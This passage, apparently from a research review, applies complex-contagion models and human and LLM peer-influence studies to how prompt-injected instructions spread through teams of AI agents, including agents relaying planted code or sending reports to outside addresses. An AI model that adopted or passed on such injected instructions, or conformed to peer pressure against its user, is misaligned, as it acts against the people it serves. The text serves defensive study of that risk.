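In this version of the model, longer memory removes the critical mass because it keeps an adopter infected for longer, giving the adopter more chances to convert others with a single dose. Longer memory also gives doses more time to add up, but that isn't what removes the critical mass, because the first few adopters hardly ever reach the same agent twice.

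Slow recovery has the same effect as a longer memory. Dodds and Watts show that if adopters take an average of τ extra steps to recover after their total falls below their threshold, the critical value of p becomes 1/(P1 × (T + τ)). Agents with a memory of 10 steps that keep relaying the instruction for 20 extra steps have the same critical value, 0.67, as agents with a memory of 30 steps. Shortening agents' memory of past contacts may therefore do little to help a defender if agents that have adopted the instruction keep passing it on.

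The model counts doses without recording who sent them. Because agents meet at random in a large population, two doses almost always come from different agents. A value of P2 measured with doses from different agents may not apply to an agent that reads the same file twice.

### Reach against reinforcement

Random meetings also leave out the network structure that Centola and Macy studied. In their main simulations, a member who needs two adopting neighbours never adopts with only one. Eckles and colleagues, in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), let members sometimes adopt below their threshold. With even a small chance of this, long ties sped up the spread instead of slowing it.

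Wan, Riedl and Lazer went on to vary the chance of adoption both below and above the threshold in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*. In their model, each contact succeeds with probability p1 until a member has met a set number of different adopters, and with probability p2 from then on. Unlike P1 and P2 above, both are chances per contact. If the set number is two, the worked example (5% after one dose, 30% after two) corresponds to a p1 of 5% and a p2 of 26%.

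The simulations covered combinations in which p2 was at least as high as p1, with 100 runs of each on a clustered ring and 100 on random networks with the same number of links. Random ties give a contagion more reach, but clustered ties give it more reinforcement. In the first step, three starting adopters with six neighbours each can reach 14 others on a random network. If the three are side by side on the ring, they reach only 6 because their neighbourhoods overlap, but two of those 6 are in contact with all three adopters.

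Reach usually mattered more. Even in the conditions most favorable to clustering, spread reached at least five percentage points more of the population in the clustered network than in the random one in only 22% of the combinations. In most of these, adoption was very unlikely without reinforcement and very likely with it. The clustered network never had that large an advantage unless p2 was at least about 1.9 times p1, and Wan and colleagues note that studies of peer influence among people rarely find a ratio above two.

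A contagion on a random network can keep spreading through first contacts alone. If each member has k neighbours and adopters are influential for only one step, this requires a p1 (the probability of adopting after one contact) of only about 1/(k − 1), or 11% for ten neighbours. The required p1 falls to 2.3% if adopters remain influential for five steps. If they remain influential indefinitely, clustering has an advantage only when p1 is close to zero.

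This also accounts for a result that seemed to support Centola and Macy, who found that random ties slowed the spread even when thresholds had some randomness. Wan and colleagues repeated the test with different amounts of randomness. Spread was faster in the clustered network than in a fully random one when a single adopting neighbour had about a 2% chance of success, but slower when that chance was 12%. They suggest that Centola's 2010 field experiment, where spread was also faster with clustering, had conditions that favoured clustering, including few neighbours and a brief period of influence. For injected instructions, a link between two otherwise separate teams can be dangerous even when reinforcement is strong, as long as the first contact succeeds often enough.

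## What human adoption data show and how they mislead

The models in the last two sections depend on how often a first contact succeeds and how often a second one succeeds after the first has failed. Researchers have tried to measure both in people since at least 2010, and their results conflict. Experiments tend to find reinforcement, while social media records often suggest that repeated contacts have very little effect. Some of this conflict is real, since people don't respond to everything in the same way. The rest may come from two statistical illusions that bias results in opposite directions, and either can mislead anyone who logs contacts between AI agents.

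### Experiments that controlled who heard from whom

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, recruited 1,528 people from health websites and matched each with six or eight anonymous "health buddies". He tracked who registered for a health forum that nobody outside the experiment could see. Whenever someone registered, the system emailed an invitation to that person's buddies, so every invitation someone received came from a different buddy's registration. Centola randomly assigned people to either a clustered network, in which a person's buddies had buddies in common, or a network with random links.

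The experiment used six pairs of networks, each running for three weeks from a single seed. On average, the forum reached 54% of people in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered ones. Simple contagion should spread better through random links, because fewer invitations go to people who already have one. Reinforcement also seemed to affect commitment. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one invitation came back to the forum, compared with over 30% after two and 40% after three.

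Centola's data on individuals are harder to interpret. Participants were more likely to register after a second invitation than after one, and a third increased the likelihood by less. But an old email may keep prompting people to register while it sits in the inbox. In that case, two independent emails would double the daily chance of registering even without reinforcement. The comparison between networks doesn't have this weakness, so it is better evidence.

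*Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) measures this more directly, using a marketing experiment that covered about 2.5 million people on a mobile phone network. The experiment randomly varied how many of a person's friends (up to two) were encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. Having one friend who used the coupon raised a person's chance of using it within a week by 1.0 percentage point. Having two such friends raised it by 6.0 points, with a margin of error of about 2.4. If each friend's effect had been independent, two friends would have raised it by only 2.0 points (1 − 0.99²).

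The first friend converted only 1% of people, while the second converted about 5% of those the first had not converted. This more than satisfies P2 > 2 × P1, the condition for a critical mass in Dodds and Watts's model. Lee and colleagues conclude that independent cascades cannot explain the result. They also found in simulations that mild reinforcement can leave no visible sign in an outbreak's growth. While adopters are rare, hardly anyone has two adopting friends, so the total grows exponentially, as in simple contagion.

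Both experiments varied the number of *people* making contact. Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues compared the effect of more sources with the effect of more messages in *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (2017). They built 39 Twitter bots, which attracted about 25,000 followers, many of whom followed several bots. In late 2014 the bots promoted eight new hashtags, such as #getyourflushot, by posting about them and retweeting one another.

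Mønsted and colleagues fitted two models to the followers' retweets. In the first, every tweet that a user saw had the same independent chance of prompting a retweet. In the second, only the number of distinct bots mattered, and the chance of a retweet followed an S-shaped curve with a soft threshold. The second model fitted better, whatever share of the tweets they assumed users had seen. The first predicted too few retweets after a few exposures and too many after many, so extra tweets added less than they would have if each had acted independently. The same data therefore look like saturation when exposures are counted by tweet and like reinforcement when they are counted by bot. An agent that opens one poisoned file three times resembles a follower who sees three tweets from a single bot.

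The experiment has two weaknesses. The models differ both in what they count and in the shape of their curves, and Mønsted and colleagues didn't fit a model in which distinct bots act independently. More seriously, the number of bots each person followed wasn't randomly assigned. The bots shared a list of accounts that had followed any of them back, and then all of them followed those accounts. People who followed many bots had therefore returned many follows from strangers, and such people may retweet more readily anyway.

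### Platform records in which repeats do little

Digg was a site where users voted for news stories and could see their friends' votes. Ver Steeg, Ghosh and Lerman (2011), in *What Stops Social Epidemics?*, examined 3,553 stories that reached its front page in June 2009. When one friend had voted for a story, 1.3% of users voted for it too. If each friend's vote had an independent effect, about 12% of users with ten voting friends would have voted, but the actual share was roughly a tenth of that. Ver Steeg and colleagues fit the data better with a model in which only the first exposure counts, the "Only-Listen-Once" case of Kempe and colleagues.

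Saturation had a large effect on Digg because its users shared many friends. About 63% of the people exposed to a story had more than one friend who voted for it, so many exposures reached people who had already seen it and not voted. Most cascades reached less than 0.1% of active users.

However, nobody recorded who looked at the site. Ver Steeg and colleagues point out that the share of users who vote depends both on whether they visit and see their friends' votes, and on whether they then vote. A user who never logged in counts as having resisted all ten friends. If a user logged in only once, after all ten had voted, they saw the story with a badge showing the number 10, so they had ten sources but only one contact. Logs of AI agents can have the same fault if they count the messages sent to an agent rather than the messages it read.

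Even the direction of the effect can depend on the analysis. In *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media*, Kozitsin and Proskurnikov (2026) tracked likes on 308 local news posts among about 290,000 users of VKontakte, a Russian social network. Users were more likely to like a post when more of their friends had already liked it. But this association turned negative once the analysis controlled for how many separate circles those friends came from and how active the friends of friends were. The number of friends and the number of circles were so closely correlated that Kozitsin and Proskurnikov advise caution in interpreting either effect separately.

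The number of exposures needed for adoption also depends on what is spreading. Romero, Meeder and Kleinberg compared different kinds of Twitter content in 2011 and, according to Kozitsin and Proskurnikov, found that political hashtags needed reinforcement from several sources, while more ordinary content often spread after a single exposure. Injected instructions may differ in the same way. An agent might adopt an odd formatting rule after one exposure but send a report to a stranger only after receiving the instruction from more than one source.

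### Thresholds measured one person at a time

Platform records show what each person did with the number of adopting friends they happened to have, but not what the same person would have done with more or fewer. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (2025, revised 2026), Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues asked people directly. They offered 399 participants seven "products", each an urn of 40 balls. Participants who took a product drew a ball, which earned 300 points if blue and nothing if orange. Those who declined earned a certain 100 points, and points were worth real money. For each product, participants stated what they would do if zero, one, two, three or four of their four peers took it.

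About 93% of the answers fitted a threshold, meaning that once a participant said yes at some number of peers, they also said yes at every higher number. The thresholds depended heavily on the product:

| Product | Average threshold among adopters (peers out of 4) |
|---|---|
| 90% blue, nothing hidden | 0.30 |
| 90% of visible balls blue, half the balls hidden | 1.59 |
| 50% blue, nothing hidden | 1.83 |

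The result in the last row is surprising, because participants could see the exact odds and their peers knew nothing more. Lazzaro and colleagues suggest that the choice may have been close enough for any signal to tip it, that people were unsure how much they valued the gamble, or that they were simply conforming.

Thresholds also differed between people. The share who needed at most one peer fell from 83% for the first product in the table to 36% for the second, but every product had some such people. The product and the participants' measured traits accounted for 35% of the variation in thresholds among adopters, and adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 60%. When Lazzaro and colleagues simulated networks using the measured thresholds, long ties either helped the spread or made no difference. They suggest that Centola's forum may have had fewer low-threshold people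 because the forum's benefits were limited and uncertain and doing nothing was the default.

This method also has limits, because participants saw the numbers of peers in increasing order, which may have made their answers artificially consistent, and they responded to a number on a screen rather than to a series of contacts. But the experiment shows that one population can contain people who need no persuasion, people who need several peers, and people who never adopt. Analyzing these groups as if they were one gives misleading results.

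### Why repeats can look weaker than they are

Suppose that 20% of agents adopt an injected instruction the first time they read it. The formula for independent contacts gives 67% adoption after five readings, but only if every agent has the same 20% chance. The table compares this case with two others that have the same average chance.

| Where the 20% comes from | 1st contact | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Adopted after five |
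|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent has a 20% chance | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Chances vary, following a Beta(0.2, 0.8) distribution | 20% | 10% | 6.7% | 5% | 4% | 39% |
| One agent in five always adopts, the others never do | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The columns for the second to fifth contacts give repeat-contact probabilities. The Beta distribution is a standard way to model probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. With these settings, about 37% of agents have a conversion chance below 1% and about 17% have one above 50%. The first contact converts most of the easily persuaded agents, so those left for the second have an average chance of only 10%. At the m-th contact, the average is 20% divided by m. The share of agents still unconverted after five contacts is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.933 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 61%.

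Each agent in the table keeps the same chance of adopting at every contact, so this is simple contagion throughout, but an analyst who saw only the pooled figures in the second row would report saturation. Digg users who never logged in are like the agents in the third row that never adopt, and they could account for some of the flat response in the Digg data.

Differences between agents can also hide real reinforcement. Suppose 200 of 1,000 agents always adopt at the first contact, while the other 800 never adopt at the first but adopt 10% of the time at the second. The pooled adoption rate falls from 20% to 10%, as in the second row, even though the rate among those 800 rises from 0% to 10%.

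This depends on the differences lasting from one contact to the next. If an agent's 20% comes from randomness in how a language model picks its words, each reading may be close to a fresh draw, as in the first row. If it comes from which model the agent runs, the third row may be more accurate. In Wang's experiment, two models always passed the planted code on and two others never did. An average over a team that mixed those four would be almost useless for estimating the effect of a second reading.

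### Why repeats can look stronger than they are

The opposite illusion arises when the agents that are easier to persuade also receive more contacts. In the next table, 1,000 resistant agents have a 10% chance of adopting at each contact, and 1,000 susceptible agents have a 40% chance. All of them read the instruction once. Every susceptible agent that hasn't adopted then reads it again, but only 100 of the remaining resistant agents do.

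| | Resistant agents | Susceptible agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it once | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Adopted at first contact | 100 (10%) | 400 (40%) | 500 (25%) |
| Read it again | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Adopted at second contact | 10 (10%) | 240 (40%) | 250 (36%) |

The pooled rate rises from 25% to 36%, which looks like reinforcement, although neither group responds better to the second contact. If all 1,500 remaining agents had read the instruction again, the pooled rate would have fallen to 22%. The same agents can therefore appear to show reinforcement or saturation, depending on which of them read the instruction again.

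Contagion itself produces this pattern. An instruction spreads further in a team whose members adopt it easily, so they keep encountering it in one another's output. In a resistant team it dies out early, and few members encounter it a second time. Agents with many exposures therefore come mostly from susceptible teams. The same problem can affect any data in which exposures were not randomly assigned, including data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

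Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions*, show how strong the effect can be. In Simpson's paradox, a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within every subgroup. They modelled groups of 20 members, with transmission rates that varied between groups from 0.01 to 10 and were mostly near the bottom of that range. Within each group, every additional carrier added the same amount to a member's risk. In the pooled data, the first few carriers added almost no risk and further carriers suddenly added a lot, as if everyone had a threshold. The jump occurred because the groups with many carriers were mostly those with high transmission rates. Pooled data can even suggest reinforcement (each additional carrier adds more risk than the last) when every group has saturation (each adds less).

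### Telling a mixture from reinforcement

In *Emergent contagion complexity*, Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) call this false appearance of reinforcement "emergent complexity" and propose a way to detect it. They simulated a network of 256 members in two communities, with an average of 18 neighbours each. At each step, each infected neighbour had an independent chance of passing on the contagion, 1% in one community and 4% in the other. When they fitted a single curve to everyone, it had the S shape that researchers usually take as a sign of complex contagion.

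For example, members with two infected neighbours come mostly from the 1% community, where their risk is about 2%. Those with ten come mostly from the 4% community, where it is about 34%. A curve through those two points climbs much faster than it would if every contact independently carried a 1% risk, which would give only about 10% at ten neighbours. The effect depends on the communities being fairly separate and differing in susceptibility. When Tang and colleagues scattered the two types of member at random across both communities, the pooled curve stayed close to the one expected from simple contagion.

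They first score how far a fitted curve departs from the formula for independent contacts, allowing for uncertainty in the fit. A high score means that the pooled curve doesn't look simple, but gives no reason. To find the reason, they go through these steps:

1. Fit the data with one curve for everyone, then with two curves and members sorted between them, then with three, and so on. The curves can take any shape that never falls as the number of infected neighbours rises.
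2. Leave a fifth of the members out of each fit, and test how well the fitted curves predict when those members became infected. Repeat until every member has had a turn at being left out.
3. Choose the smallest number of curves whose predictions are about as good as the best.

The data support real reinforcement if one S-shaped curve predicts as well as several, and a mixture if two simple curves predict clearly better. The test works because each member's susceptibility is consistent. A member from the 1% community remains hard to infect even on the rare occasions when it has many infected neighbours, and a single pooled curve fails to predict this. In 20 simulations of each kind, the method picked the right number of curves every time.

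These were favourable conditions, with a known network and two well-separated communities that differed greatly. The simulated members also recovered and caught the contagion again, so each one provided many observations. An agent that adopts an instruction once and keeps it provides far fewer. If the only data are pooled counts of first adoptions, a mixture and a real change in response can look identical. Tang and colleagues have not yet found emergent complexity in the records of a real contagion. Their result makes the mixture a serious rival explanation for earlier findings of reinforcement, but it does not show that those findings were wrong.

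### When two contagions help each other

Even if all agents start out alike, two things spreading at once can also look like reinforcement if each makes the other more effective. Hébert-Dufresne, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *One pathogen does not an epidemic make*, give the example of measles and distrust of vaccines in Samoa. After two children died because nurses had prepared their vaccine wrongly, first-dose coverage fell from over 75% in 2017 to about 40% in 2018. The measles outbreak of 2019 killed more than 80 children. Someone who tracked only the measles cases would have seen the disease become more contagious for no apparent reason.

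Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young (2019), in *Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement*, proved that in a well-mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone, the two explanations can match exactly. Suppose a carrier of the first contagion alone passes it on at rate β, and a carrier of both passes it on at a higher rate, αβ. An observer who sees only the first contagion measures the average over all its carriers:

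effective rate = (β × carriers of the first only + αβ × carriers of both) / all carriers of the first

If β is 1% per contact and α is 5, the effective rate is 1.4% when a tenth of the carriers have both contagions and 3% when half do. If the share with both grows as the first contagion spreads, each contact will seem more effective as adopters become more common. A social reinforcement model with the same rising rate produces an identical outbreak, so you couldn't tell which model is right even from perfect case counts for the first contagion.

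Among AI agents, the second contagion could be benign. Suppose a note spreads through a team's shared memory, telling everyone to treat the project notes as official requirements. Agents that have adopted it may be more likely to adopt an injected instruction from those notes and to repeat it as a requirement. A log that tracked only the injected instruction would then show it becoming more effective over time, and an analyst might attribute the increase to the growing number of adopters.

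In their simulations, knowing the network was not enough to tell the three kinds of contagion apart. Statistics such as the number of infected neighbours a member had when it caught the contagion separated simple contagion from the other two, but could not separate interacting contagions from reinforcement. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues conclude that measuring reinforcement by watching real outbreaks is practically impossible, and recommend complex contagion as a convenient description whatever the cause. Random assignment makes reinforcement easier to measure. In the coupon experiment, chance decided whether a person had one or two encouraged friends, so other things spreading through the phone network should have affected both groups about equally.

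## How AI agents respond to the number of peers who endorse something

Researchers can measure peer influence much more directly in language models than in people. They can ask the same model the same question hundreds of times, starting from an empty context each time, and change only the number of peers who agree. Because researchers set that number, agents that are easier to persuade do not end up seeing more endorsements. The results still conflict, with some models barely responding until several peers agree and others responding most strongly to the first.

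### S-shaped responses

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, asked a very small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to accept or reject forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston. The prompt stated that k of the agent's 10 peers had accepted the forecast and that the others had not weighed in. The model had to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. A language model gives every possible next token a score before it picks one, so Banerjee and Moghaddas could calculate the chance of adoption from the scores for the two answers:

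p(k) = 1 / (1 + e^(D − A))

where A is the score for ADOPT and D is the score for DECLINE.

As the number of endorsing peers (k) rose from 0 to 10, the chance of adoption followed an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first, then steep, then nearly flat again. On the lower half of the curve, each additional peer raised the chance by more than the last, which is reinforcement. Independent endorsements can't produce the flat start, because each would add less than the one before.

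Suppose that, in the formula, A starts 4 points below D and each peer closes the gap by one point. The chance of adoption is 2% with no peers, and rises to 5%, 12%, 27% and 50% with one, two, three and four. Each additional peer raises the probability by more than the one before, even though each changes the scores by the same amount. A model could therefore show reinforcement without reasoning about how many witnesses make a claim credible.

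Banerjee and Moghaddas summarise each curve by its threshold, the number of peers at which adoption reaches 50%. With a second small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the threshold was 2.1 peers for a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. Qwen's threshold for a plausible forecast was 3 peers when the prompt described them as professional meteorologists, but 9.4 when it described them as people known for spreading rumours. Background information that Boston was having a heat wave or a cold snap also raised Qwen's threshold for 22°C. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that adoption depends on how well a claim fits the model's existing beliefs.

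However, the experiment partly built the threshold into the agent. The default persona was a reasonable person called Morgan, with the instruction "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", unless the claim was clearly false. When Banerjee and Moghaddas changed the persona, skeptical Qwen agents never adopted a claim, even when all ten peers endorsed it, while credulous ones adopted it after a single peer did. The results show that a small model can apply a threshold rule and adjust it to the claim and the source, but they are weaker evidence that models have such thresholds by default.

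An earlier study, *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025), found an S-shaped curve without that instruction. The researchers reminded each agent of its previous yes-or-no answer, told it what percentage of its peers had given the opposite answer, and asked for a final answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when only a minority disagreed. But every peer who didn't disagree with the agent agreed with it, so the curve combines the effects of more opposition and less support.

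### Responses that level off early

Larger models can respond strongly to the first peer. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model chose a word to fill a gap in a sentence, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all chosen a word the model favoured less.

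When the model sometimes produced both words on its own, a single participant raised its use of the less favoured word by 22 percentage points. Ten participants raised it by 49 points, but five were enough to produce nearly all of that increase. The second to fifth participants added only six or seven points each on average. When the other participants chose a word with a very different meaning, even ten of them had no effect. In the Boston experiment, by contrast, enough peers could lead an agent to accept even an implausible forecast.

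Reinforcement can be present even when the pooled response curve levels off. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) gave 23 open-weight models questions that the models had answered correctly alone, along with wrong answers from supposed peers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, one wrong peer changed 11.2% of the correct answers and four changed 22.8%. If each of the four peers had independently had an 11.2% chance of changing an answer, 38% would have changed, so the pooled figures look like saturation.

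But Hussain and Nielbo set each model to pick its highest-scoring answer every time, so a model that resisted one peer on a given question would, in principle, resist that same prompt however often they repeated it. Of the answers that did not change with one wrong peer, 14.7% changed with four. On those questions, the extra peers led the model to adopt an answer it had rejected, which is reinforcement. This effect is hard to see in the pooled figures because the most easily changed answers had already changed with the first peer. Differences between agents create the same illusion, but here the differences are between questions.

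### The contacts who have not joined in

The Boston experiment always mentioned ten peers in its prompt, so it couldn't show whether the model responded to the number of peers who endorsed something or to the share who did. Baumann and Starnini separated the two. They told Mistral 7B that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it a political post, and stated that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post. The model answered YES or NO to whether it would share the post. They collected 200 answers for each combination of m and k, with k up to 155, and repeated this for four posts.

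Whether an agent shares a post depends on more than the proportion of its contacts who support the post. An agent with 2 supporters among 10 contacts shared a post at most 1% of the time, but with the same proportion, 20 among 100, the chance of sharing was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The number of supporters needed to make sharing more likely than not isn't fixed either. The table gives this threshold as a measured proportion and as the number of supporters calculated from it.

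| Accounts the agent follows | Share that must support the post | Number that must support it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12–18 |

As the network around an agent grows, it needs more supporters in total but a smaller share of its contacts.

For agents with few contacts, the wording of the post mattered most. If one of three contacts supported the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it 82% of the time. The figure was 23% for a post about defunding the police, 20% for "Migration must be limited" and 2% for "Migration must be stopped". The gun post could often spread from a single sharer, while "Migration must be stopped" almost always needed more than one. The model and the rest of the prompt were identical, so the model alone does not determine whether contagion is simple or complex.

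The gun post also shows how much silent contacts can matter. An agent had an 82% chance of sharing it when one of three contacts supported it, but at most a 1% chance when two of ten did. The number of supporters had doubled, but the number of silent contacts had risen from two to eight. An agent that finds an odd requirement in a colleague's notes usually learns nothing about the colleagues who ignored it. None of these measurements shows how an agent would respond when it knows how many peers endorsed something but not how many there were in total.

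### From one agent to a network

Baumann and Starnini then tested whether measurements of one agent could predict how 1,000 agents would behave together. In their full simulation, the model made every decision, and they queried an agent again whenever another of its contacts shared the post. For the prediction, they replaced each query with a random draw from the measured probabilities. The predicted cascades closely matched the full simulation, including the point at which a small outbreak suddenly became a large one, although two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

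On a sparse network, where agents had two contacts on average, the gun post could jump from 1.6% initial sharers to about 73% of the population. The final reach of the other posts on that network grew smoothly with the number of initial sharers, without such a jump. Accurate predictions required accounting for how many contacts each agent had. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured responses over agents with different numbers of contacts, their predictions of the final share of sharers were off by 14 percentage points on average.

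Each simulated agent knew only the post, m and k, and remembered nothing, so the measurements covered everything that could affect its decision. This makes the close match less surprising, and Baumann and Starnini say they expected agreement under these conditions. Working agents also know their task, the text of each message and often their own earlier decisions, so anyone predicting their behavior would have to measure the effect of each.

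The theory of complex contagion predicts that clustering helps a claim spread when one adopting neighbour is almost never enough to make an agent adopt it. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested this in a smaller simulation of 30 agents, each with six neighbours on average. They chose a forecast of 36°C, close to the point where spread becomes uncertain. Across 100 runs on each kind of network, the forecast reached an average of 67% of agents on clustered networks and 43% on random ones. With Mistral, the figures were 83% and 65%.

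In this simulation, the prompt converted each agent's neighbours into a count out of ten, so an agent with three adopting neighbours out of six read that 5 of its 10 peers had accepted the forecast. This conversion leaves the results unaffected only if the model responds solely to the share of peers who adopt, and Baumann and Starnini found that the related Mistral model also responds to other factors. The agents behind the clustering result were also told to follow "enough trusted peers", so that result shows the effect of such a rule on a network.

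Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, tried to reproduce Centola's health forum experiment and got a different result. Their 16 agents had personality profiles based on survey data and four contacts each. Two agents started as adopters, and the rest received a notice when a contact adopted. In a set of five runs with different profiles, clustering increased adoption once, made no difference once and reduced it three times. On average, adoption among the other 14 agents was 14 percentage points lower on the clustered network.

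In one run that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, half of the agents that received a notice adopted the behaviour, whether the network was random or clustered. On the random network, all 14 agents received a notice and seven adopted. On the clustered network, the adopters were all in one area and the four agents connecting it to the rest refused, so only eight agents received a notice and four adopted. Clustering led to fewer adoptions in this run because the behaviour reached fewer agents, and the extra reinforcement did not make up for that.

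The results across eight models are less one-sided. In 40 runs, clustering helped the behaviour spread in 10, hindered it in 16 and made no difference in 14. With so few agents per network, chance could easily produce a split of 16 to 10, so the runs show no reliable advantage for clustering but don't establish that random networks are better. The environment doesn't seem to explain the result, since simple rule-based agents in it did spread the behaviour further on the clustered network when Zheng and colleagues averaged five runs.

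The two simulations may have produced different results because their agents differed in how much reinforcement they needed. Banerjee and Moghaddas report that their agents almost never adopted without reinforcement and almost always did with it, and Wan, Riedl and Lazer found that clustering helps under those conditions. In the run that Zheng and colleagues describe, notices converted half of the agents they reached, and reach should matter more when conversion is that easy. Prompt wording could also explain part of the difference. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the instruction that sets up the agents' role, one model's score for reproducing the direction of human results across 30 experiments varied from 0.22 to 0.59, on a scale from −1 to 1.

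### When agreement sustains itself

To test whether agents would abandon a claim, Banerjee and Moghaddas told them that they already believed the forecast, that k of their 10 peers still accepted it, and that the others had dropped it. The agents could answer MAINTAIN or ABANDON. The researchers then simulated a network of 30 agents in which they gradually raised the share of permanent believers to as much as 40%, which pushed the population towards agreement, and then gradually removed this pressure.

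Once the population agreed, it continued to agree after the pressure was removed. Agreement took more pressure to create than to keep, and the difference was largest for the implausible forecast of 45°C. Agents resisted that forecast at first but kept it once everyone around them had accepted it.

This test shows what happens when the original pressure stops and nobody argues against the forecast. At full agreement, each agent read that all ten of its peers still believed the forecast, the condition most likely to maintain its own belief. A correction from a trusted source might have changed the agents' beliefs. But if agents treat injected instructions similarly, deleting the web page where an instruction began will not be enough to stop it once a team's members can cite one another.

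### Reported consensus is not repeated contact

Nearly all of these experiments measure how agents respond to *reported consensus*, where the agent reads a claim once, along with a statement that several others have accepted it. In *repeated contact*, the agent reads the claim itself several times, possibly without any evidence that anyone else has accepted it. An agent that reads "5 of your 10 peers accept this" has had only one contact.

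A high chance of adoption at k = 5 is the chance that an agent adopts on first contact with a prompt that mentions five peers, not the chance that it adopts on a fifth contact. The mention may also be false, and the agent can rarely check it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source can change how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing in the conversation confirms where the evidence came from.

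The same number of peers giving the same answer can have very different effects depending on how the peers are labelled. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.4% when the model and its peers were all labelled as members of "Group Blue", and 4.2% when the peers were in "Group Green" instead, though the groups had no meaning.

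Simulations repeat these single decisions under different assumptions about when an agent reconsiders. Baumann and Starnini let an agent decide again only when another contact has shared the post. Banerjee and Moghaddas give each undecided agent a new chance at every step, even if none of its neighbours has changed. With a 5% chance per decision, an agent would have a 54% chance of adopting over the 15 steps of Banerjee and Moghaddas's clustering simulation. Under Baumann and Starnini's rule, an agent with only one contact who ever shared the post would decide once and have a 5% chance of adopting.

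In both simulations, agents have no memory of having refused, so at the second decision the model reads the new count as if it were seeing the claim for the first time. A real agent with its earlier refusal in context might refuse again to stay consistent, or give in because the request keeps coming back. The curves for k peers are compatible with either behavior, so they don't show whether repeated contacts reinforce one another.

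*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) came closer to testing repeated contact. Twelve agents discussed policy for online platforms over six rounds. From the second round on, each agent saw one adversarial post and four posts from ordinary agents per round. The adversarial posts all came from one account in one condition and from four accounts in another. Both conditions delivered 60 adversarial posts and differed only in the number of adversarial accounts and the wording of their posts.

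Four accounts had no reliable advantage over one. On a scale from −3 to +3, four accounts moved agents' opinions 0.06 points further in the attacker's direction than one did with four small open-weight models, and 0.04 points less with three somewhat larger models. Both differences were compatible with zero. This is evidence against the idea that separate sources are inherently more persuasive than repeated posts from one source.

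However, the agents never saw two adversarial accounts agreeing side by side, and no message included the number of accounts that supported the position. Perhaps the number of sources matters only when agents can see it in their context. If so, a shared memory that displays three colleagues' notes together could influence an agent more than the same three notes read in separate sessions.

### From claims to commands

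A threshold of three peers for a weather forecast or six contacts for a political post doesn't establish how many endorsements would make an agent obey an injected instruction. An agent can accept a forecast without acting on it, but obeying an injected instruction may mean sending a file or changing a program, often against the user's wishes and despite training that gives tool results the lowest priority.

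Some experiments have come closer to measuring actions. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether agents in business scenarios complied with a regulation. Some models complied much more after learning that a similar company had been fined. Learning that one had escaped an audit significantly affected only two models, reducing their compliance by 41 and 28 percentage points. A report about one peer was enough to change what these agents did, but imitation may not fully explain the change because the report also altered the likely penalty for breaking the rule.

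The strength of the reported support may matter little for some workplace norms. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models conformed to a norm 80–88% of the time on average, depending on how much authority the prompt gave the norm. They followed a norm that a few people had mentioned casually about as often as one ordered by senior management. If an injected instruction looks like an ordinary team norm, a single mention could be enough, and a threshold measured with forecasts would greatly underestimate the risk.

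Another obstacle is that Banerjee and Moghaddas, and Baumann and Starnini, allowed only one-word answers with no reasoning, whereas agents often work through a problem before they act. In experiments by Soffer and colleagues, asking models to reason first cut conformity to the wrong answer from 13.3% to 6.7%. Hussain and Nielbo found a similar benefit on questions the models could work out for themselves, but no clear improvement on questions that relied on recall. An agent can sometimes check a forecast or a calculation, but it may have no comparable way to work out whether its employer wants a report sent to an outside address.

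The dependence on plausibility is the result most likely to carry over to injected instructions. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* explicitly links it to indirect prompt injection, because an attacker can choose text that fits what the model already considers likely. An instruction to send a supplier report to one more address fits the dispatcher's job and might succeed after a single contact. An instruction to delete the company's accounts does not fit the job and might fail however many colleagues appear to support it. A study that averaged over both could find a threshold that neither instruction has.

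## How often a single contact passes an injected instruction on

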